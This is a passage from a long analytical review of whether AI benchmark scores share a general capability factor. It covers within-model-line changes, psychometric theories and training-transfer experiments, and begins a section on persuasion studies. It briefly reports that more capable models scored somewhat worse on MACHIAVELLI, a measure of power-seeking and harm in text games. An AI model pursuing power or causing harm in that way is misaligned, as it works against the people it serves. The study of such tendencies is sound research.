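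The WMDP correlations are negative only because models score lower on it for knowing more. Models with higher capability scores knew more about cyberattacks and about biological and chemical weapons, and these correlations are among the strongest in the study. But WMDP is a set of written questions, much like several of the benchmarks behind the capability score, so it is weaker evidence of whether a model can carry out an attack.

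More capable models did somewhat worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and harm in text games, but all the scores were fairly close. These results are for models available in 2024, and Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the measurements as training methods change.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion even for a single property. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A direct measure of the mismatch, called RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy on MMLU. The Brier score, which researchers also use to measure calibration, had a correlation of 0.96. The reason is that the Brier score adds together two quantities:

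Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*),

where *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that level of confidence. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09, while a model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, and only their accuracy differs. A persuasion test that also gave credit for factual accuracy could follow general capability in the same way, even if better models were no better at changing people's minds.

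## Differences between models and change within one model line

BenchPress and the other methods that predict hidden scores compare models with one another. Evaluators often need to predict change within a model line, meaning one developer's successive releases or a group of models descended from the same base model. For example, they may want to know whether a developer's next release, if it is better at mathematics than the last one, will also be more persuasive. A correlation across models from many lines does not show whether skills improve together within one line.

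### An example with nine releases

Suppose three developers each release three models, and testers score all nine on mathematics and persuasion. Each cell gives the mathematics score first.

| | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 40, 52 | 50, 51 | 60, 50 |
| Line B | 60, 62 | 70, 61 | 80, 60 |
| Line C | 80, 72 | 90, 71 | 100, 70 |

Across the nine models, scores in mathematics and persuasion correlate at about 0.85, so both tests would load strongly on a general factor. But within each model line, every new release gains ten points in mathematics and loses one in persuasion, so the correlation is −1.

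Σxy in the formula for the correlation coefficient is 1,140 for these models. Differences between the model lines' averages contribute 1,200 to that sum, and changes within the lines contribute −60. The differences between the averages are so large that they almost completely hide the changes within the lines. A forecaster who fitted a straight line to all nine points would expect persuasion to rise by 3.8 points for every ten-point rise in mathematics.

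The numbers are fictional, but something similar could happen. Developer C might lead on both tests because it has more money and better data than its rivals, while all three developers aim their updates at mathematics. Conversely, two skills can rise together in every line and still be uncorrelated across lines if the developers start with different strengths.

### The same problem in psychology

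Psychologists know this problem from research on people. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, restates an argument he first made in 2004. He describes psychological data along three dimensions: people, tests and occasions. Ordinary factor analysis uses data from many people on one occasion, while a study of change uses data from one person on many occasions. The two analyses can find different factors, even when the tests are identical.

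Results about differences between individuals apply to change within one individual, and vice versa, only if the process is *ergodic*. For scores that follow a bell curve, this means that each person's averages and correlations stay constant over time and that everyone follows the same statistical model, with the same factors and loadings. Learning breaks the first condition because it changes a person's average. Model lines also break it, because developers intend each release to improve on the last. They probably break the second condition too, because developers train their models differently.

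Molenaar's argument rules out assuming that the two patterns match, but they may still match in a particular case. Data from people suggest they often don't. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes research in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively across people, but a small share of individuals were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid.

The closest parallel to AI benchmarks is a study by Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. They tested 101 adults aged 20 to 31 on about 100 days each, using nine tests of memory and mental speed. They then compared how test scores correlated across people with how they correlated across each person's own days.

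One of their measures adds up the nine tests' weights on the first component. The sum reaches its maximum of 3 when all the weights are equal, as they nearly are when a general factor affects every test. It was 2.93 across people but averaged only 2.08 across a person's days. When the researchers removed longer-term trends, such as improvement with practice, the average fell to 1.06. They also used the correlations across people to predict a person's good and bad days on one test from the other eight. With the trends removed, the predictions for almost all the tests were no better than assuming the person scored their average every day.

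However, a new AI release differs from the last because its developer retrained it, which is more like practice than like the daily ups and downs that a bad night's sleep may cause in a person's scores. The better comparison is therefore with the data that still include practice, where the general factor was weaker than across people but clearly present.

*Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* argues that researchers can use a formal theory to predict which patterns should appear across people and which within a person, and then look for both.

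### Release date as a confounder

Release date can make two skills correlate even if nothing else connects them, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. The effect is largest when the models span many years. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

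Krakauer tried to remove this effect. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models from seven organisations, released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half the cells in his table are empty, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on each of five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate science). The first component accounts for 90 percent of the variance.

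For each benchmark, Krakauer then fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept how far each model scored above or below that line. Release date explained from 47 percent (GSM8K) to 72 percent (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. If date were the only link between those two benchmarks, their scores would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58.

With the trend removed, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive and averaged 0.71. The lowest was 0.47, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Without GPQA Diamond, 22 models had complete scores on the other four benchmarks, and the share fell from 93 to 81 percent. Release date therefore makes the general factor look stronger than it is, but most of the factor remains after the trend is removed.

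This is good evidence that the factor is more than a shared upward trend, but it doesn't show what happens within a line. Suppose the three developers in the nine-release example all publish their releases on the same three dates. Removing the date trend then raises the correlation between mathematics and persuasion from 0.85 to 1, because only the differences between developers are left, even though the correlation within each line is still −1.

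### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately.

| Period | Share on four benchmarks | Share on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 64% (4 models) | |

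He concludes that the general factor rose and then fell. In his account, it peaked while every developer took the same approach of training larger models on more data, and weakened when they began to specialise in models that reason at length, use tools or have extra training in programming.

The samples are far too small to establish this. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component's share would average about 60 percent with four models and about 72 percent with three, so the 64 percent in the last period is close to what chance would produce. Krakauer calls the result for that period descriptive and says that his significance test does not work with so few models. In the seven sets of models where he could apply the test, it supported exactly one factor each time.

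He is more confident about the drop from 92 to 77 percent on five benchmarks, which he attributes to real differences in how developers built their models. He argues that a six-month period leaves little time for a trend to inflate the correlations. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, long enough for MATH scores to rise by about 37 points at the average rate of progress in his data. Some of the 92 percent therefore probably comes from differences in release date.

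Range restriction could also explain the drop. If the spread of the general factor halved between the two periods and nothing else changed, the first component's share would fall from 92 to 75 percent. Chance is a third possible explanation. In a sample of seven models, a correlation of 0.9 between two benchmarks has a margin of error that runs from 0.46 to 0.99.

Krakauer's other evidence for a change is not much stronger. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark data rotates the first component by 6.4 degrees, which he calls "the Great Rotation". An angle that small (its cosine is 0.99) would hardly change models' scores on the component.

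He also finds that seven of the ten correlations turn negative once he subtracts the general factor, and infers that skills trade off against each other. Most of this follows from the arithmetic. If five tests have equal weights on the first component, subtracting it leaves five residuals that sum to zero for every model. A model that is above its own average on one test must then be below it on others, and the expected average correlation is −0.25. Krakauer's average is −0.24. The grouping of the residuals, with MATH close to GPQA Diamond and GSM8K close to HumanEval, may be real. But evidence of a trade-off would have to come from a model line in which one skill rises and another falls.

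### Releases that gained some skills and lost others

Claude Opus 4.7, released by Anthropic in April 2026, is such a case. The security blog post *Two Red Bars* lists six changes from Opus 4.6 that Anthropic published at the launch. The two long-text results come from devtake's *Claude Opus 4.7 is here, and the long-context benchmarks got worse*, and thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* gives the same figures for the shorter of the two.

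| Test | What it tests | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv | reading scientific charts | +13.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | software work | +10.9 |
| OSWorld | operating a computer | +5.3 |
| GPQA | graduate science | +2.9 |
| CyberGym | hacking | −0.7 |
| BrowseComp | finding facts on the web | −4.4 |
| MRCR v2, 256,000 tokens | finding details in long texts | −32.7 |
| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | the same, in longer texts | −46.1 |

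The losses on MRCR v2 are much too large to come from rounding or luck. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection, an earlier version of the test was also among the hardest benchmarks to match with any other, so the test may depend on a fairly separate ability.

The hacking score changed by only 0.7 points, and devtake reports that Anthropic held back some of the model's hacking abilities so that it could release the model widely. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, scored ten points higher on CyberGym. A public model's score may therefore reflect its developer's decisions as much as the limits of the developer's technology.

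*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise a whole from scattered visual cues. GPT-4o recognised 21.6 percent, GPT-5.1 22.3 percent and GPT-5.5 only 15.6 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 2.9 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on average, but its scores rose by more than 34 points on each of two families of tasks and fell by 33 on another.

Some reported losses are weak evidence that a newer model is worse. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive Llama models of the same size. The two older ones matched the direction of the human results in 13 of 14 cases and the newest in 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

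A new version of a model can also fail on questions the old version answered correctly, even when its overall skill improves. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined how well models judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rate of lost correct judgements was 4.8 percent with one prompt and 11.5 percent with another. Such losses matter to a company that relies on those answers, but they are not evidence that one skill falls as another rises.

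Changes in behaviour can be just as uneven. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) scored models on conversations with people in distress. Most model families improved steadily, but GPT-5 dropped by 2.44 points on "advice restraint", a loss that did not show in its overall score. An early draft of the paper also reported a drop for Claude Opus 4.7, but that comparison used only four conversations that both versions had completed. When the researchers ran both versions on the same 30 conversations, the newer one did better.

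The size of an update may matter too. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compared models on measures of bias and similar faults. After four major version changes, the newer model had the lower score on 26 of 30 measures. After three smaller updates, it had the lower score on 12 of 22, about as many as expected by chance.

### Why developers' own comparisons are hard to use

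Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, reporting on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 "with gains in various aspects of agentic performance". The question requires comparisons like this, within one model line, but the developer chooses which tests to report.

The benchmarks that companies report change from release to release. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) tracked 52 benchmarks across the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model families, using the companies' own publications. Within a family, scores on benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, generally moved in the same direction. But once a family did well on a benchmark, the company tended to stop reporting it for later releases. Few benchmarks therefore cover a whole model line,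 and those that do are mostly ones on which the line has never done very well.

Software around the model can also distort a comparison. An agent works through a harness, a program that passes it instructions and carries out its commands. *AutoLab* (2026), a test of long research and engineering tasks, ran Kimi K2.6 on the same 25 tasks with different harnesses, and the model's average score was 0.21 with one and 0.64 with another. If a developer improves its harness between two releases, the newer model can appear more skilled at everything the harness affects. With the harness held constant, *AutoLab* found modest gains in most of the model families it compared, and the gains varied by type of task.

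### What a model's ancestry predicts

Freely downloadable models have much larger families, because anyone can modify a base model or merge several models into one. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, studied more than 140 descendants of one base model, Qwen 2.5-7B. For 18 of them, they predicted each score by averaging the scores of the model's closest relatives, and correlated the predictions with the actual results.

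The correlation was 0.61 for soft reasoning (MuSR), 0.43 for graduate science (GPQA) and 0.18 for instruction following (IFEval). Tamura and colleagues infer that fine-tuning and merging change instruction following a great deal but leave specialised knowledge and complex reasoning closer to the parent's level. With 18 models, the margins of error overlap (0.20 to 0.84 for soft reasoning and −0.32 to 0.59 for instruction following). Still, the pattern fits Hardy and colleagues' finding that post-training goes with large gains in instruction following. In a broader test with 200 models from many families, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.38 for soft reasoning and 0.37 for instruction following.

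A second method needs no family records. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) had each model continue 128 fragments of text, 32 times each. Two models count as similar if they often continue a fragment in the same way. The researchers used only these similarities to predict benchmark scores for model families they had left out when fitting the method. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average. Within single families, the average correlation was 0.64, though some correlations were small or negative.

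The result within families is limited evidence about model lines because these families contain models of different sizes as well as successive versions. Some of the 0.64 may reflect larger models producing different text and scoring higher. Both studies also predict each benchmark separately, so they show that related models resemble one another, but not whether a descendant that improves in mathematics also improves in anything else.

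The resemblance also matters for studies that pool thousands of models, because a few large families can produce a strong correlation, just as lines A, B and C do.

### How many releases a test would need

Opus 4.7's results on long texts show a reliable drop, and one such drop is enough to refute the claim that every release raises every skill. Testing the weaker claim, that skills *tend* to rise together within a line, requires far more data.

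With only three releases, two unrelated skills will show a correlation stronger than 0.9, positive or negative, 29 percent of the time. Comparing scores is also misleading when both rise over time, because any two rising series correlate. A better method is to compare gains, checking whether a release that improves more than usual in mathematics also improves more than usual in persuasion. But three releases give only two gains per skill, and a correlation between two pairs of numbers is always 1 or −1 (unless either skill's two gains are equal).

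Pooling data from several model lines would make it easier to detect a correlation between gains in two skills. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 release-to-release steps to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Six lines with six releases each would provide 30. All the models would have to take the same tests with the same harness, and the tests would have to be hard enough for the newest models and easy enough for the oldest. Even then, a correlation would not show that improving one skill improves the other, since a developer may work on both at once. Experiments that train a model on one skill and measure the others can test this directly.

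## Why scores rise together: theories and training experiments

A correlation between two benchmarks can have several causes, which lead to different forecasts for a skill that nobody has trained. In his analysis for Epoch AI, Burnham asked whether the general factor is "deep" or "contingent". If it is deep, developers can only raise a single underlying ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. If it is contingent, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of that work.

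Burnham finds signs of both a deep and a contingent explanation. Early large language models were trained mainly to predict the next piece of fairly unselected web text, yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks, which suggests a deep explanation. But developers now spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which suggests a contingent one. He admits that this spending is not decisive evidence, because training on those data might also improve other skills.

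*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar distinction in psychology between two ways of interpreting a factor. The factor may be a common cause, as temperature is when several poor thermometers give readings that rise and fall together. Or it may be only a summary, like an economic index, which combines many figures that move together but doesn't cause them. The first corresponds to a deep factor and the second to a contingent one.

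Other explanations fall between these two:

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | Forecast for an untrained skill |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | every test draws on it | rises with the other scores |
| Many small abilities | tests share some of them | rises as far as it uses the same ones |
| Mutual strengthening | progress in one skill speeds up others | improves faster once training on it starts |
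| Shared training data | the same text helps with many tests | rises if the text happens to teach it |
| Developers' spending | some developers can pay to improve everything | stays where it is |

### Thomson's dice

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson was the first to show how tests can correlate without a general ability. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice. Throw some dice and add them up, then leave half of them on the table, rethrow the rest and add them up again. Over many repetitions the two totals correlate at 0.5, because half of the dice are the same. In general, if one total uses *n*₁ dice, another uses *n*₂, and they share *s* of them, then

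r = s / √(n₁ × n₂).

Thomson then built ten imaginary tests from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but none towards more than five. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each pupil in an imaginary class. Spearman's criterion for a general factor, which should be near 1 if such a factor exists, averaged 1.04 on these scores. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand pupils to tell his tests apart from a similar set with a real general factor.

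He had chosen the overlaps by hand, but random overlaps work too. Suppose the mind, or a language model, has a large number *N* of small independent elements, and each of ten tests draws on a random half of them. Any two tests share about *N*/4 elements, so their correlation is (*N*/4)/(*N*/2), or 0.5. The first component has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, or 55 percent of the total. Only about one element in a thousand belongs to all ten tests.

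According to Tredoux (2025) in *A Gaggle of g's*, two tests that draw on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the elements correlate at √(*p*₁*p*₂). Twelve tests that each used a random 73 percent of the elements would therefore correlate at 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found for language models. The first component would explain about 75 percent of the variance.

Tredoux thinks Thomson's model explains nothing new. Its formula is the one-factor formula with √*p* as the loading, and he sees an element that can contribute to any test as just a part of general ability. He is right about the correlations. *Measuring mental capacity* also finds Thomson's and Spearman's models statistically indistinguishable, although they describe the brain very differently. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at the scores themselves. Expected scores would lie on a line if there were one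 factor and on a plane if there were two, but Thomson's many elements would not confine them in this way. Random error in the scores would make that difference harder to see.

Training can distinguish the two models more easily. If one ability drives all ten tests, training that raises it would raise all ten scores. In Thomson's model, training that improved every element of one test would improve only about half the elements of another. A new skill might also depend mostly on elements outside the pool. If it used as many elements as each test does but took only a fifth of them from the pool, it would correlate with each test at only 0.1.

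Thomson warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction, since his dice showed only that Spearman's evidence could not settle whether it exists. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to Thomson's model because some very narrow tests load heavily on *g*, which is odd if a high loading means that a test uses many elements. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the data behind this objection are solid.

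### Skills that strengthen one another

The mutualism model borrows its mathematics from ecology, where species can help one another to grow. Learning words helps a child to reason, for instance, and reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. van der Maas and colleagues write the growth of each skill as

growth of *xᵢ* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*/*Kᵢ*.

Here *xᵢ* is the level of skill *i*, *aᵢ* is its growth rate, and *Kᵢ* is the level it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. *Mᵢⱼ* is the help that skill *j* gives it, and the sum runs over all the other skills. The first part of the equation is ordinary growth that slows down near a limit, and the second part is the help. Growth stops when

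*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*.

If two skills would each reach a limit of 10 alone, but each also gains half of the other's level (a strength of 0.5), both end up at 20. A person whose limit for the first skill is 12 reaches 22.7 in that skill and 21.3 in the second, although the limit for the second is still 10. Across many people whose two limits vary equally and independently, the final skills correlate at 0.8.

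With more skills, much weaker help is enough. If ten skills help one another with a strength of 0.075, their correlations are about 0.5, as in Thomson's model. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that equal help between all skills produces exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

Studies that follow people over time give mutualism some support. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) tested 566 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in abstract reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. In simulations where a rival theory was true,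 samples of that size almost always favoured it. But these studies follow only two skills, both common in intelligence tests. Gignac has also objected that *g* is already stable at age three, whereas mutualism should make it grow stronger during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his reasoning in a reply.

The growth rate *aᵢ* multiplies both parts of the equation, so a skill that an AI model never practices does not grow, however much the model's other skills could help. If mutualism is right, a model with strong mathematics might learn to negotiate faster than a weaker model would, but it would still need practice at negotiating.

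### Shared data and developers' spending

Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores on different tests correlate even without a common mechanism. The overlap alone is not enough, because a correlation requires differences between models, and models that learned exactly the same things would not differ. Data can cause a correlation when some developers have more or better text than others and that text helps with many tests.

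Developers can also choose training text to match the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method in which researchers rank documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, train a small program to recognise the top tenth, and use it to filter the rest of the collection. Models improve when the data match the tasks. A developer who did this for twelve benchmarks at once could raise all twelve scores even if they had nothing else in common.

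Spending can have the same effect more generally. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that benchmark results influence what developers choose to improve. Suppose a model's score on each test depends equally on its developer's total budget and on that developer's special interest in the test. If budgets and interests vary independently, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. One ability, Thomson's elements, mutual help and budgets can all produce the same table of correlations, so nobody can tell which is responsible by analyzing that table alone.

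In Burnham's contingent world, models would keep improving broadly for as long as developers had money and data for everything, but developers would have to pay for every gain on every benchmark. A skill that no customer wanted and no benchmark measured would fall behind. He proposes finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and checking whether scores on it correlate with scores on the rest. He says this is difficult because outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual.

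In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators don't need a theory of this kind. They think evaluators need only *generality*, a model's average performance over a range of tasks, and not *realism*, the belief that a hidden property called intelligence produces that performance. This is reasonable if evaluators can sample the tasks they care about, but the usual test batteries leave out persuasion and physical work.

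### Training for the test task

Preparing models for tests can make their scores rise together even if no questions leak. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding examples in question-and-answer form. They consider this legitimate and compare it to athletes training at high altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

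They studied 56 base models, meaning models that have learned from text but have had no post-training, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For each of two benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), they fitted the formula

accuracy = guessing rate + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*,

where *C* is the computing power used for the initial training, *c* is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and α is the rate of improvement after that. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

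Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all the models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test and about 600,000 mathematics problems before the GSM8K test. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each. When only a group of older models got the extra training, they scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than copies without it, gains similar to the newer models' original lead.

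A further experiment separates knowledge from test format. ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, usually score a model by which answer it rates as most likely to follow the question. In that format, newer and older models differed by about one point or less. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. On MMLU itself, the lead nearly vanished without the lettered options. Skill at choosing among lettered options can therefore raise scores in science, common sense and general knowledge at once, and it partly explains why newer models score higher on so many tests.

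Uneven preparation can also hide a general factor, because a model may have been trained for one test and not for another. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models from six families the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Two benchmarks ranked a typical pair of models in the same order about 76 percent of the time without this training and about 88 percent of the time with it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70 to 86 percent, and from 74 to 93 percent among Qwen models alone.

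After equal practice, the models still differed mainly along one dimension, and those with more initial training ranked higher on it. Base models' ability to predict new text, measured before any practice, also agreed well with their later benchmark rankings. These results are strong evidence that test preparation does not create most of the general factor.

The high percentages are partly due to the choice of models and tests. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range strengthens any general factor. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks on which practice gave anomalous results, such as many models failing to improve.

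Their factor describes how well models do *after* practice on a task, which they call a model's potential. This fits the deep view fairly well. Scores agreed less when models had not practised, as is the case for any untrained skill. A developer with a stronger base model may be able to train a better negotiator than its rivals can, even if that model is no better at negotiating when it is released.

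### Training on one subject and testing others

The most direct evidence comes from training a model on one subject and testing it on others. Researchers mostly use two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

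Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model supplied correct solutions with its reasoning written out. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers. The table gives scores in percent.

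| Test | What it tests | Base | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
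| HaluEval | detecting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| CoQA | questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

With three more mathematics tests included, reinforcement learning improved all twelve scores, while supervised fine-tuning improved five and lowered seven. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models and found a similar difference between the methods. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and choice of words less than supervised fine-tuning did. This may be because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers instead of copying another model's.

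Some of the gains are probably smaller than they look. A base model that scores 10.7 percent on planning questions may not be giving answers in the required form, which either kind of training could correct. Huan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning's average relative gain on the four tests that need little reasoning was 29 percent of its gain in mathematics, but nearly nine tenths of that figure comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10 percent. The 11-point gain in programming is better evidence of a broader improvement, because supervised training on the same problems lowered the programming score.

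In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on four subjects separately, with 5,000 problems each. The logic problems were about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, and the puzzles were of 36 other kinds. The table shows gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
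|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every gain was positive, but their sizes varied widely. On average, training on another subject raised mathematics scores 82 percent as much as training on mathematics did. The figure was 50 percent for science and only 11 or 12 percent for logic and puzzles.

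In the science column, the gains from training on mathematics or logic may consist largely of learning to give a valid answer. The model began at about 10 percent on GPQA, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and was still below 25 percent after either kind of training.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model's training data contained a lot of mathematics but few logic problems or puzzles. Reinforcement learning on almost any subject would then bring out mathematical ability that the model already had. This would explain why training on knights-and-knaves problems improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics problems did. They did not vary the initial training data, so this remains a conjecture.

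Reinforcement learning in one subject does not always improve a model's performance in others. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics modestly improved scores on most other mathematics tests, but the gains did not readily carry over to code, science or logic. Models with 14 billion parameters got worse at Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out an arrangement from a list of clues.

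*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) supports the contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning, though only within mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The gains on four standard mathematics benchmarks came in the reinforcement learning stage. The model's score on real analysis counterexamples doubled from 0.23 to 0.46, although real analysis supplied only 6.7 percent of the problems in that stage.

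### What transfer implies about the causes

These results do not fit the extreme deep view, in which there is only one ability for developers to raise. Training on logic raised logic by 77 points but puzzles by only three, and supervised training on mathematics raised some skills while lowering others. The results do not fit an extreme contingent view either, because it implies no gains outside the subject of the training. Its supporters could count better answer formats as one more thing that developers pay for, but the gain in programming is harder to explain that way.

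Thomson's model explains uneven gains better, since two tests may share many elements or few. In its simple form, though, it can't explain losses, because improving an element never lowers a score. Yang and colleagues found a large loss when they trained an AI model on science and then on mathematics. Its score on the science test fell from 38.3 percent to 25.4 percent after the mathematics training.

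The same experiment is a rough test of mutualism, which predicts that a model will learn a subject better if it has already learned another. Across the twelve possible orders, earlier training on another subject raised the final score in five cases and lowered it in seven, for an average change of −1.2 points. Training on mathematics first raised the science score by 2.5 points, while training on science first lowered the logic score by 7.6. This is weak support for mutualism at best, though the subjects may help one another more during the much longer initial training.

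Training on all the subjects together worked better than training on them one after another in the worst orders. A model trained on all three scored 80 percent in mathematics, 40 percent in science and 95 percent in logic, compared with 83, 38 and 88 percent for models trained on one subject each. At least at this scale, developers can therefore improve every subject at once without giving up much in any one. This makes the spending explanation more plausible but does not show that spending is the main cause of the correlations between commercial models.

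The explanation that fits best is that broad initial training gives models a common potential and later training brings out parts of it unevenly. But the experiments by Huan, Yang and their colleagues used Qwen models with 14 billion and 4 billion parameters, and other models may have different strengths to bring out.

### From text tasks to people and objects

None of these experiments measured whether training on mathematics makes a model better at persuading people or handling objects. CoQA, the closest of Huan and colleagues' tests to a conversation, requires a model to find facts in a passage but not to persuade anyone. Zhang and colleagues included Social-IQA, which covers social situations, but like PIQA it consists of written questions, and a model can correctly identify how an angry customer feels and still make the customer angrier when it responds.

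Some of what carries over from one text test to another may also be just the habit of answering in the required format, which does not help a system calm a suspicious listener or grip a wet glass.

Skills also differ in how easily training can reward them. A program can check a mathematical answer in moments, so a model can practise on thousands of problems. Practising persuasion requires listeners, or a reliable substitute for them, and post-training has to base the reward on their reactions. Practising physical tasks requires a robot or an accurate simulation.

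If reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a model has already learned, it may affect social and physical skills differently. The internet is full of arguments, sales pitches and apologies, so a language model may have learned much about persuasion before anyone trains it to persuade. Text contains far less about the forces and timing involved in moving a hand. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on mathematics alone, leaving another copy unchanged, and comparing how well the two persuade similar groups of people or control the same robot.

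## Persuasion: experiments with human participants

To compare how well two AI models persuade, researchers have to run an experiment on people. They usually ask participants to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, randomly assign some to read a model's message or talk to the model, and then ask everyone again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between this group and a control group. If agreement averages 62 after a conversation with the model and 50 in the control group, the effect is 12 points.

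### Single messages and model size

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested in spring 2024 whether larger models write more persuasive messages. The researchers had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten political issues and ran a survey experiment with 25,982 American adults. The average effect was 5.8 points, and each tenfold increase in a model's parameters was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points.

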